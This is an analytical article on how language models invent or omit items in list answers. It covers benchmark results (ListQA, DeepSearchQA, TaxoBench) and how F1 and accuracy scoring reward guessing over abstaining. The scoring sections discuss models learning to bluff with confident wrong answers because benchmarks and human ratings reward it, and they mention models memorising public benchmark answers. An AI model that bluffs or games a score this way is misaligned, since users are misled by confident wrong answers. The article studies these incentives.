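Among models run without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best. Reasoning raised the F1 of all eight models tested both ways, by between 2.7 and 9.2 points. In one case it changed how the model interpreted the question. When asked who made up the Midwest Regional Team of a 2018 college basketball tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed four universities without reasoning. With reasoning, it named four of the six players and one player who was not on the team.

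It is unclear how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from reasoning, because its reasoning cannot be turned off. But it ran on a low reasoning setting and produced less text than the three other reasoning models whose output the researchers broke down in detail, and all three scored lower. This suggests that it leads because it has more of the facts stored.

Scores varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 39% of the questions and averaged about 57% on the others. Every model did better on questions about fixed historical facts than on questions limited to certain years, and models did worst on African and Asian subjects. This weakness barely affects the overall scores because 78% of the questions concern the United States. Models typically scored only one to three points higher on lists of three than on longer lists,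 probably because F1 gives partial credit.

### Invented answers and missing answers

Separating invented answers from missing ones requires precision and recall, which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report for the hand-graded lists. In the table, *r* is the number of spurious answers per correct one, calculated from the average precision.

| Model | Precision | Recall | r | Answers per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
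| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.385 | 0.383 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.346 | 0.372 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.155 | 0.191 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

These models had both low precision and low recall. A model that left out whatever it did not know would have low recall but high precision, so these models mostly filled the gaps in their knowledge with wrong answers. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave about as many answers as the reference lists contain (4.67 on average), but around 60% of its answers were wrong.

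The test encourages guessing to some extent. Its instructions specify that every list has between three and ten items, so a model with only one answer has a reason to guess two more. The scoring also gives no credit for declining to answer. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 listed only one or two items on 12% of the questions.

Many of the wrong answers were also partly right. Half of the hand-graded lists came from questions that ask for details, where one wrong or missing detail makes the whole item wrong. When simple text matching was used to score each detail separately, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 51% and a recall of 42% on questions that ask for details. Its F1 was only 22% when each item had to be right as a whole. The true share of correct details is probably somewhat lower than 51%, since text matching can credit a common detail such as "Won" by chance.

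On plain lists, which avoid this problem, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 42% precision and 39% recall under text matching, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 67% and 60%. Even Gemini, the best model tested, therefore gave about one spurious answer for every two correct ones. The real ratio is probably a little better, because text matching misses correct answers that are worded differently.

Extended reasoning reduced invented answers more than missing ones. When answers were scored by text matching across all the questions, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision from 44% to 52% and its recall from 38% to 43%. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's precision from 46% to 51% and its recall from 40% to 43%.

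Some apparent hallucinations come from ambiguous questions. One question asked which Academy Awards *All Quiet on the Western Front* won, and its reference list has the four awards won by the 2022 film. Qwen 3.5 122B named all four and added Best Picture, Best Director and Best Sound, which the grader counted as three hallucinations. But a 1930 film with the same title did win Best Picture and Best Director, so only Best Sound is wrong for both films. The model's real mistake was to merge the two films' awards into one list without saying so. Language models have long had trouble with ambiguity. In tests in 2024, they usually gave one right answer to an ambiguous question but did badly when they had to give several.

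### What changes when the model has the source

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each question. F1 rose by between 34 and 65 points.

| Model | F1 from memory | F1 with the page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 |

The larger models had more trouble recalling the facts than putting them into a list. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the page, its gap between plain lists and lists with details shrank from 21 points to 3. The small Ministral model still had a gap of 15 points with the page, so it also had trouble picking the right rows and columns out of a table. Gemma 4 31B scored well below GPT-5.4 mini from memory but above it with the page, so a ranking by memory can be a poor guide to which model will read a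 document best.

These gains are larger than a user should expect from an ordinary web search. The models received the same page that the question writers had used, so they did not have to find it, compare it with other sources or work out whether it was complete. Even with this page, Claude Opus 4.6 was 15 points short of a perfect score.

### Searching the web for a complete list

*DeepSearchQA* tests whether AI agents can find the pages themselves. Its 900 prompts cover 17 fields, and many require several steps. Some have a single answer that is hard to find, and others need a complete list. In one prompt, the agent starts with British cities where the average house costs less than £200,000, then narrows the list using data on green space, employment and clean air zones, each from a different source.

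Gupta and colleagues put every response into one of four categories. For the question "Which countries border Austria?", they would work as follows:

- **Fully correct:** all eight neighbours and nothing else.
- **Correct with extraneous answers:** all eight neighbours plus at least one wrong country, such as Croatia.
- **Partially correct:** some of the neighbours but not all, with or without wrong countries.
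- **Fully incorrect:** none of the neighbours. A response that claims there is no answer also belongs here.

The table shows the results from January 2026, in per cent. The partially correct column is 100 minus the sum of the other three categories.

| Agent or model | Fully correct | Extraneous answers | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
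| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 71.0 | 22.2 |

F1 is higher than the share of fully correct responses because it gives partial credit. For Gemini Deep Research, fully correct responses contribute 66.1 points to its F1 score of 81.9. The other 15.8 points come from the 24% of responses that were partly correct, which had an average F1 of about 0.66.

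Gupta and colleagues call the gap the "Last Mile Problem" because agents often find most of the answers but miss a few obscure ones. A list that misses one of five valid answers has an F1 of 0.89, while a list with half the valid answers and no wrong ones has 0.67. An average of 0.66 therefore suggests that many lists had larger errors than a few missing answers. Prompts with a single answer may also lower the average, because adding a second answer to them reduces F1 to zero.

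The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a higher F1 than GPT-5 but fewer fully correct responses, although the difference in fully correct responses is within the margin of error.

The extraneous column counts only responses that contain every valid answer plus at least one spurious one. Partially correct and fully incorrect responses can also contain spurious answers, so the column doesn't measure a model's overall hallucination rate. Gemini Deep Research's figure is 10.3%, but the share of its responses with at least one spurious answer could be anywhere from 10.3% to 33.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom found every valid answer, so its figure of 1.9% doesn't show that it rarely adds wrong ones.

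### Stopping too early or too late

A fairer comparison uses only responses that contained every valid answer and measures the share that also contained a wrong one. That share was 13% for both Gemini Deep Research and Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 10% and 21% for all ten systems that Gupta and colleagues tested. Yet Gemini Deep Research found every valid answer five times as often as Haiku. Better agents were much better at finding answers, but not clearly better at leaving out wrong ones. The comparison probably makes the weaker models look better than they are, because they tended to find every answer only on the easier prompts.

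Some extra answers are closely related to the correct ones. Gupta and colleagues give the examples of an agent that lists New Hampshire and Vermont as the states bordering Maine, when only New Hampshire does, and one that adds Pluto to the eight planets. They interpret such additions as hedging, in which an agent includes doubtful answers instead of choosing between them.

Gupta and colleagues also describe a case in which GPT-5 Pro had to list the botanists with papers in an Oxford library collection who had never held a particular professorship. It found the botanists but did not remove those who had held the professorship. They call this a stopping failure, but "filtering failure" would be more accurate, because the model had already found all the candidates and a longer or shorter search would not have helped.

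GPT-5 Pro stopped too early on a question about airport punctuality. It found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data but reported that it could not open the file. Gemini Deep Research found the same data, then went on to other sources and got part of the answer. One advantage of GPT-5 Pro's response, for someone who needs a reliable list, is that they know the answer is missing.

When Gupta and colleagues increased the number of attempts per prompt from one to eight, the share of fully correct answers rose from 67% to 86%. But if a prompt counts as solved when any of the eight attempts is right, a user would need a way to recognise the right attempt to get the same benefit.

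### Results from mid-2026

Scores have risen sharply since January. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its own model, reports *DeepSearchQA* F1 scores of 95.0 for Kimi K3, 94.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, each at its highest effort setting. Developers have since released newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from better models, because the test conditions also changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 of 40.2 in January, while LLM Stats's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a page that collects developers' results, lists 91.3 for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. Better search tools probably explain much of that jump. In the January results, systems built for research generally outperformed models without such a set-up. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not disclose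 which software ran its test or which model graded the answers.

In *DeepSearchQA* (2026), OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, tested several models with different search engines and search limits. It scored responses by exact match. The best result, from August 2026, was 77.0% for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% confidence range of 73.9% to 79.9%. The table shows how the search limit affected two models that used Perplexity's search engine.

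| Maximum search turns | GPT-5.6 Sol, complete answers | Cost per question | Claude Opus 5, complete answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | $0.12 | 38.9% | $0.09 |
| 5 | 59.8% | $0.25 | 64.7% | $0.44 |
| 25 | 73.6% | $0.57 | 76.5% | $1.69 |

More searching helped both models a great deal, and Claude Opus 5 gained more. In one of OpenRouter's examples, an agent stopped searching too soon. Asked which universities appeared in three QS rankings for 2021, it never searched separately for the US ranking and named only Harvard and Yale, missing Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. It reported 55% confidence, which would have warned a careful reader. Both of its answers were right, so its F1 would be 0.57, but it scored zero under OpenRouter's rule.

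OpenRouter's 77% and Moonshot's 95 come from different models and different measures, and OpenRouter's agents could read search excerpts but not full pages. The two figures therefore do not contradict each other, and the difference between them does not show how many of Kimi K3's lists were imperfect.

An F1 of 95 alone does not show how many responses were perfect, or whether the errors were inventions or omissions. If the imperfect responses were all completely wrong, 95% of responses would be perfect, but if each only missed one of five valid answers, just 55% would be. A developer that reports F1 could show both by also publishing the four category shares.

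High scores may also partly reflect memory. The questions are public, and OpenRouter warns that models may come to memorise the answers.

### Finding papers on a subject

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a more open task. It gave them the topics of 72 highly cited survey articles about language models and asked them to find the important papers on each topic and organise them into categories. The reference list for each survey contains the papers its authors had categorised, an average of 53 per survey.

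The best of the seven original agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of these papers. Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents. In the table, the number of matching papers is calculated from recall and the average length of the reference lists.

| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Matching papers | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 11 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
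| Kimi K3 | 66 | 11 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 13 | 23.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 13 | 25.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |

Two of the newer agents had higher recall than o3, but mainly because they listed more papers. Qwen3.8-Max listed about 136 more papers per survey than o3, and only about two of those matched the reference list. Kimi K3 listed nearly twice as many papers as o3 without finding more of the right ones.

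Qwen3.8-Max improved on its predecessor, however. The older agent listed 43 papers per survey, with 4.4% recall and 7.8% precision. The new one listed four times as many papers and found nearly six times as many matches, with about the same precision.

The two rounds of tests used different setups. The original agents ran through their ordinary apps and received the survey's topic. The newer ones ran through programming interfaces and received a neutral description of the topic and an instruction not to copy existing surveys. Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt because current agents can find the source survey if they know its exact title. The recall reported for o3 was somewhat higher than its average of 17.8% over three runs, so the newer agents' advantage in recall is probably larger than the table suggests.

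A relevant paper can be missing from the reference list, so the low precision does not mean that most of the papers the agent listed were hallucinations. The reference lists also stop at each survey's publication date, so an agent loses precision when it recommends good papers published later.

### Memory, search and knowing when to stop

Kimi K3 had an F1 of 95.0 on *DeepSearchQA* and 19.7 on *TaxoBench*. Both tests involve web search, so access to the web cannot explain the difference. *DeepSearchQA*'s prompts set conditions that an agent can check, such as a population between one and two million, and often name the source to use. *TaxoBench* has no such rule for deciding whether a paper is important enough for a survey, and two experts would not choose exactly the same papers. Some of the difference therefore reflects disagreement about what belongs on the list rather than a failure to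 search.

The best way for a user to get a good list depends on the question. When the answers are in one known document, such as a table of award winners, giving the model that document works much better than relying on its memory. The model can also clearly stop when it reaches the end of the table. When the answers are spread over many pages but the conditions they must meet are clear, an agent with a high search limit can often find them all, and someone can check each answer against the conditions.

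An open subject has no natural stopping point, and a longer list includes more useful papers but also more irrelevant ones. A researcher who wants a starting point may prefer o3's 35 papers, while one who wants to miss as little as possible may accept Qwen3.8-Max's 171. Even the longer list omitted about three-quarters of the papers the experts had cited.

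## How scoring rules reward or discourage guessing

Most tests penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank one, so a model can gain points by guessing. Some of the wrong answers in current models' lists may therefore come from this scoring as well as from gaps in the models' knowledge.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that abstaining never has the highest expected score, because some answer always has a chance of being right, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

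Scoring rules matter because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model rates replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under the judge's instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply containing hallucinations might get a 5 or 6.

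The researchers also compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it ranks first on accuracy despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained, not because it knew less.

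### Stating the penalty in the question

Taking points off for wrong answers is an old way to discourage guessing, which the American SAT exam once used. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can consider it when deciding whether to answer, and adding these penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

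For example, a question might come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this penalty as 2.) Awarding 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

The test of this idea used a consistency check in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. The table shows average SimpleQA scores with and without the check.

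| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Stated penalty of 1, no check | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises every score under the penalty, so developers have a reason to adopt the check only when scoring includes the penalty. The check raises scores even when the question does not mention the penalty. With an unstated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly helped GPT-5 without the check, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

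### Objections to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, rather than to incentives. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns in text and cannot detect when a continuation no longer matches the facts. On this view, "I don't know" is just another pattern. They conclude that only an outside program that checks claims against a trusted source and blocks those that fail can eliminate hallucination.

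Despite the objection, the two positions overlap. Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to pretraining, and use incentives to explain why later training has not removed them. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives may reduce how often a model guesses, which is what a hallucination rate measures.

Training experiments suggest that penalising wrong answers can discourage guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 1 cut a small model's wrong answers from about 15% to under 2%, and the model abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. On difficult maths problems, the same penalty cut another model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and reduced its correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty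 of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then declined 34% of the problems. A penalty of 20 made the puzzle model useless because it declined every puzzle. The models achieved these results without an outside checker, though some errors remained.

Stating a penalty alone did much less. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models maths, medical and science questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% of the answers wrong. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Each would have scored higher by declining every question.

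Even a rise in abstention does not prove that a model is taking the penalty into account. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention but instead lowered it by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the models mostly reacted to the mention of abstaining.

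Moon also showed the models a candidate answer and told them the probability that it was correct. The threshold still had little effect on their decisions, so poor self-knowledge does not fully explain the result. Larger models may behave differently, but a benchmark with stated penalties should use several penalty values and check that models abstain more as the penalty rises.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their replies, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model could learn to bluff from these ratings even if every benchmark penalised errors. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might therefore learn to abstain in tests that mention a penalty and keep guessing elsewhere.

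### Which items to include in a list

For a list, the choice between answering and abstaining applies to each item. Suppose a correct item earns 1 point, a spurious item loses *k* points and an omission scores 0. If an item has probability *p* of being valid, including it changes the expected score by

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k.

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, listing an answer raises the expected score only when its probability of being correct, p, is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). This threshold is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.75 for k = 3 and 0.9 for k = 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so a model loses nothing by listing every answer it can generate.

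Suppose a model is 99% sure that Germany borders Austria, 80% sure of Liechtenstein and 30% sure of Croatia. It should list Germany and Liechtenstein at *k* = 1 or *k* = 3, but only Germany at *k* = 9. The right *k* depends on how much a wrong item harms the user.

The threshold applies to each item, not to the list as a whole. If a model's confidence is 95% for each of nine items and 40% for a tenth, its average confidence is about 90%. At k = 3, including the tenth item still lowers the expected score by 1.4 points.

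This rule neither rewards nor penalizes omissions. If it also deducted a point for each missing valid answer, the threshold would fall to k ÷ (2 + k), which is 0.6 for k = 3. Rewarding abstention instead does not extend well to lists, because a model could get credit for leaving out an unlimited number of false items.

### Why F1 can reward improbable items

A short calculation shows when guessing raises F1. Take pooled F1, calculated from the total counts over all questions. If a model has given *n* answers, *c* of them correct, and there are *v* valid answers in total, then

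F1 = 2c ÷ (n + v).

Adding an item with probability *p* of being valid raises the expected number of correct answers by *p* and the number of answers by 1. The expected F1 becomes

2(c + p) ÷ (n + v + 1).

Suppose a system has given n answers, c of them correct, to a question with v valid answers. Adding another answer that has probability p of being correct raises the expected F1 when p > c ÷ (n + v), which is half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a system with accurate probabilities should include every item whose probability is at least half the highest F1 it can achieve.

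At an F1 of 0.4, including an item raises the expected score if its chance of being valid is above 0.2, or half the F1. An item with a 25% chance meets this threshold, even though such items are false three times out of four. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 0.5, however harmful errors are in practice.

The table shows the effect for an imaginary benchmark with 1,000 valid answers. The model has 300 candidate answers that are each 90% likely to be valid, 300 that are 40% likely and 500 that are 20% likely.

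| Candidates included | Correct | Spurious | Precision | Pooled F1 | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% likely | 270 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 240 |
| 90% and 40% likely | 390 | 210 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 180 |
| All | 490 | 610 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −120 |

To maximise F1, the model should include the second group, even though most of its answers are false and adding them raises the number of false answers sevenfold. With a penalty of 1, it should stop after the first group.

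The less a model knows, the lower its F1 and the more it gains from guessing. Lipton and colleagues proved that if every candidate is equally likely to be valid, listing them all is the best strategy for F1. A model that knows nothing about Austria's neighbours would get an F1 of 0.08 by listing all 192 other United Nations members, and an average of 0.01 by naming one at random.

Under F1, the decision to include an item also depends on all the other items, whereas under a fixed penalty it depends only on that item's chance of being valid. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being valid is worth including if it is the most likely item available. It is not worth including among many items with a 50% chance, because they bring the best F1 close to 2/3 and the threshold for inclusion to about 1/3.

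### When F1 is averaged by question

Some benchmarks, such as *ListQA* and *DeepSearchQA*, compute F1 for each question and average the results. If the number of valid answers to a question is known, adding an item raises the expected score for that question when the item's probability of being correct exceeds half the expected F1 of the list so far. If the number is unknown, this half-F1 rule is only approximate, because a correct item adds more to F1 when there are few valid answers.

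Adding an item to a list raises the expected F1 if the item's chance of being correct is more than half the list's current F1. This threshold varies by question, so it can't be calculated from a benchmark's average. GPT-5.4 averaged 36.5% on *ListQA*, but that doesn't mean it should include every item with at least an 18% chance of being correct. If its list for a question is already complete and correct, the threshold is 50%. If it has no correct items yet, the F1 is zero, and any guess with some chance of being correct raises the expected score.

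Suppose a question has three valid answers and a model has ten candidates, each with a 10% chance of being valid. Listing one candidate gives an expected F1 of 0.05, while listing all ten gives 0.15, even though nine of the ten will be invalid on average. If F1 were instead pooled across questions and stood at 0.4, none of these candidates would be worth including. Averaging F1 by question therefore encourages the most guessing on the questions a model is least able to answer.

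### How the ranking changes with the score

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable balance between precision and recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²)c ÷ (n + β²v).

A β below 1 gives more weight to precision, and a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. By the same steps as for F1, adding an item raises the pooled score if the item's probability of being correct exceeds the current F-beta score divided by (1 + β²). This cut-off is four-fifths of the current score for β = 0.5 and one-fifth for β = 2. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a probability cut-off of this kind is the best rule for any β. Because the cut-off falls with the score, a weak model can gain from adding items that are probably wrong even at β = 0.5, where a score of 0.4 gives a cut-off of 0.32.

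A cautious reply to the question about Austria's neighbours names four of the eight and nothing else, while a padded reply names all eight plus six other European countries.

| Score | Cautious | Padded | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | Padded |
| F-beta, β = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | Cautious |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.87 | Padded |
| Exact set match | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| No penalty (k = 0) | 4 | 8 | Padded |
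| k = 1 | 4 | 2 | Cautious |
| k = 3 | 4 | −10 | Cautious |
| k = 9 | 4 | −46 | Cautious |

The ranking reverses at a β of about 0.87 and at a *k* of 2/3. Under F1, the padded reply would still rank first with seven spurious countries, and the two replies would tie at eight. With *k* = 1, they would tie at four spurious countries.

Exact set match gives the two replies the same score, but it does affect guessing. If the items are valid or invalid independently of one another, including an item that has probability *p* of being valid multiplies the chance of a perfect list by *p*, and leaving it out multiplies that chance by 1 − *p*. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore include every item that is more likely valid than not. If the list is certain to be imperfect, leaving out doubtful items gains nothing, since every imperfect list scores zero.

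Penalised scores have no lower limit. At k = 9, a list of 40 European countries that includes all eight neighbours scores 8 − 288, or −280, and a few such lists could dominate a benchmark's average. Dividing each score by the number of valid answers stops questions with many valid answers from counting more, but does not solve this problem. Setting a minimum of zero for each question would solve it but bring back the incentive to guess. A model that would score zero anyway could add more items without lowering its score, so limiting the length of the list is safer.

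### Scoring partial lists and empty responses

Suppose the cautious reply says, "These four; there may be others." Its F1 is 0.67, and would be the same if it falsely said, "These are the only four." To distinguish the two replies, a grader can treat a claim of completeness as one more item, which earns 1 point if no valid answer is missing and loses *k* points otherwise. At *k* = 3, the cautious reply scores 4 and the overconfident one scores 1. A model that adds "there may be others" to every list avoids the penalty but never earns the extra point. This method needs a reliable reference list, so it would not suit open requests, such as a request for papers on a subject.

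A model can also express doubt about a single item, as in "possibly Croatia". Kalai and colleagues say that benchmarks should ideally account for such wording. One way is to have the model state a probability *q* for each item, and to award 2q − q² points if the item is valid and −q² if it is not. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is 2pq − q², which is highest when q = p, so overstating or understating the probability lowers the expected score. An item listed at 90% earns 0.99 points or loses 0.81, and one listed at 20% earns 0.36 or loses 0.04.

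F1 is zero both for an empty response and for a list of ten invented answers. With a penalty of *k* points per wrong answer, the empty response scores 0 and the list scores −10*k*. A grader should still distinguish "I don't know" from "There are none". The second claims that the complete list is empty, so it should earn a point if the question asks which countries share a land border with Iceland, which has no land borders, and lose *k* points if the question asks the same about Austria.

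*ListQA* gives no credit for abstention and also discourages honest partial lists. The model is instructed not to add unrequested information, which discourages it from warning that the list may be incomplete. A separate formatting score is zero for any list with fewer than three items, so the reply with two correct Dua Lipa nominations received a zero. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran list the lack of credit for abstention among the benchmark's limitations, but note that lower scores for hallucinated items indirectly indicate overconfidence.

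Claude Opus 4.7's hand-graded lists each had roughly two correct answers and three spurious ones. With a penalty of one point per spurious answer (k = 1), each list would score about −1, which is lower than the 0 an empty response would get. Rerunning *ListQA* with several stated penalties and no minimum length would show how many spurious answers models can leave out when guessing is no longer rewarded.

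## How the ratio of spurious to correct answers affects practical value

Test makers choose how many points a wrong answer loses, but the harm it does to a user depends on what the answers are for. A closed restaurant on a list of places to eat wastes a phone call, while a wrong drug on a list of treatments can injure a patient. A short calculation gives the highest spurious-to-correct ratio, r, that a particular user can accept.

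### Break-even ratios

Suppose a list has *c* correct answers and *s* spurious ones. Each correct answer is worth *b* to the user, and each spurious answer that the user accepts does harm *h*. If the user accepts the whole list without checking it, its value is

cb − sh.

Dividing by *c* gives b − rh for each correct answer, so an unchecked list is worth having if

r < b ÷ h.

Now suppose the user checks every answer at a cost of *v* each. Checking catches a share *d* of the spurious answers and, for simplicity, never rejects a correct one. Each correct answer then brings in b − v. Each spurious answer costs *v* to check and has a probability of 1 − d of getting through and doing harm *h*. The value of the list is

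c(b − v) − s(v + (1 − d)h),

so a checked list is worth having if

r < (b − v) ÷ (v + (1 − d)h).

If b = 10, v = 1, h = 20 and d = 0.9, the limit is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 for an unchecked list and 9 ÷ (1 + 2) = 3 for a checked one. The values of b, v and h must share the same unit, such as minutes or dollars.

Checking costs *v* per answer and prevents an average harm equal to the spurious share times *d* times *h*. It therefore pays when

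spurious share × d × h > v.

With these numbers, the spurious share has to exceed 1 ÷ 18, or about 5.6%. The table gives the value per correct answer at four ratios. The last three ratios come from the Austria reply, Claude Opus 4.7's hand-graded *ListQA* answers, and Qwen 3.5 122B's.

| r | Spurious share | Value unchecked | Value checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 9.4 | 8.9 | Accept unchecked |
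| 0.33 | 25% | 3.3 | 8.0 | Check |
| 1.6 | 62% | −22 | 4.2 | Check |
| 5.5 | 85% | −100 | −7.5 | Ignore the list |

If the check is perfect (d = 1), the limit simplifies to b ÷ v − 1. So if a correct answer is worth ten times the cost of a check, a list is useful as long as more than one answer in ten is correct. If a check costs as much as a correct answer is worth, no checked list is worth having, even if every answer is correct.

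### Why the same ratio can be excellent or useless

The next table uses imaginary values for four kinds of request.

| Request | b | v | h | d | Limit unchecked | Limit checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films to watch tonight | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Code changes that automatic tests can check | 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 33 |
| Materials to test in a laboratory | 10 | 8 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
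| Court cases to cite | 10 | 3 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

A list with an r of 1, where half the answers are false, is useful for choosing a film even if nobody checks it. A list of code changes with the same ratio is very good, because the tests take almost no effort to run and catch nearly every error. Such a list is worse than no list for the laboratory and the court.

An expensive check can still be worthwhile if a correct answer is valuable enough. If a successful material were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the laboratory could accept an r of 110. For the court cases, making checks more thorough helps more than making them faster, because most of the cost comes from errors the checks miss. Halving the cost of each check would raise the limit on r only from 0.25 to 0.32, but catching 99% of false cases instead of 95% would raise it to 0.88.

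Submissions to curl, an open-source data-transfer project, differ in how much human effort they take to check. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explained in January 2026 that about 200 automatic jobs test each proposed code change before anyone has to read it. A report of a security flaw needs human judgement. According to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, assessing one takes from hours to several days and usually involves several of the security team's seven members.

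Automated tests do not catch everything. Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October 2026 describes a steep rise in code changes made with AI, some of them poor. In response, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

The value of a list also depends on how many correct answers the user needs. Suppose a user can check on a map, without mistakes, whether a country borders Austria, and each check subtracts 1 from the list's value. If the user needs only one neighbour, worth 10, finding one in the Austria reply takes an average of 1.3 checks, which leaves a net value of 8.7. The list of 40 European countries has an r of 4, so finding a neighbour takes an average of 4.6 checks, which leaves 5.4.

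For a user who needs all eight neighbours, the longer list is better. If the complete set is worth 80 and an incomplete one nothing, the list of 40 has a net value of 40 after subtracting 40 for checking. The Austria reply is worth nothing because it lacks Switzerland and Liechtenstein, so subtracting 8 for checking leaves a net value of −8. Checking removes spurious answers but cannot supply missing ones, so a user who needs a complete list should look at recall before r.

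### Reports of software bugs

A request to find a program's security flaws has many valid answers, and nobody knows how many. AI tools now produce long lists of suspected flaws, which maintainers have to check. The table shows three batches of reports to curl, using counts from Stenberg's blog, including the posts *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Mythos is an AI model from Anthropic, and OSS-Scanner is Anthropic's service for scanning open-source programs.

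| Batch | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | r, counting only vulnerabilities | r, counting any real problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports from 2019 to about the start of 2024 | 415 | 64 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 8 | 0.10 |

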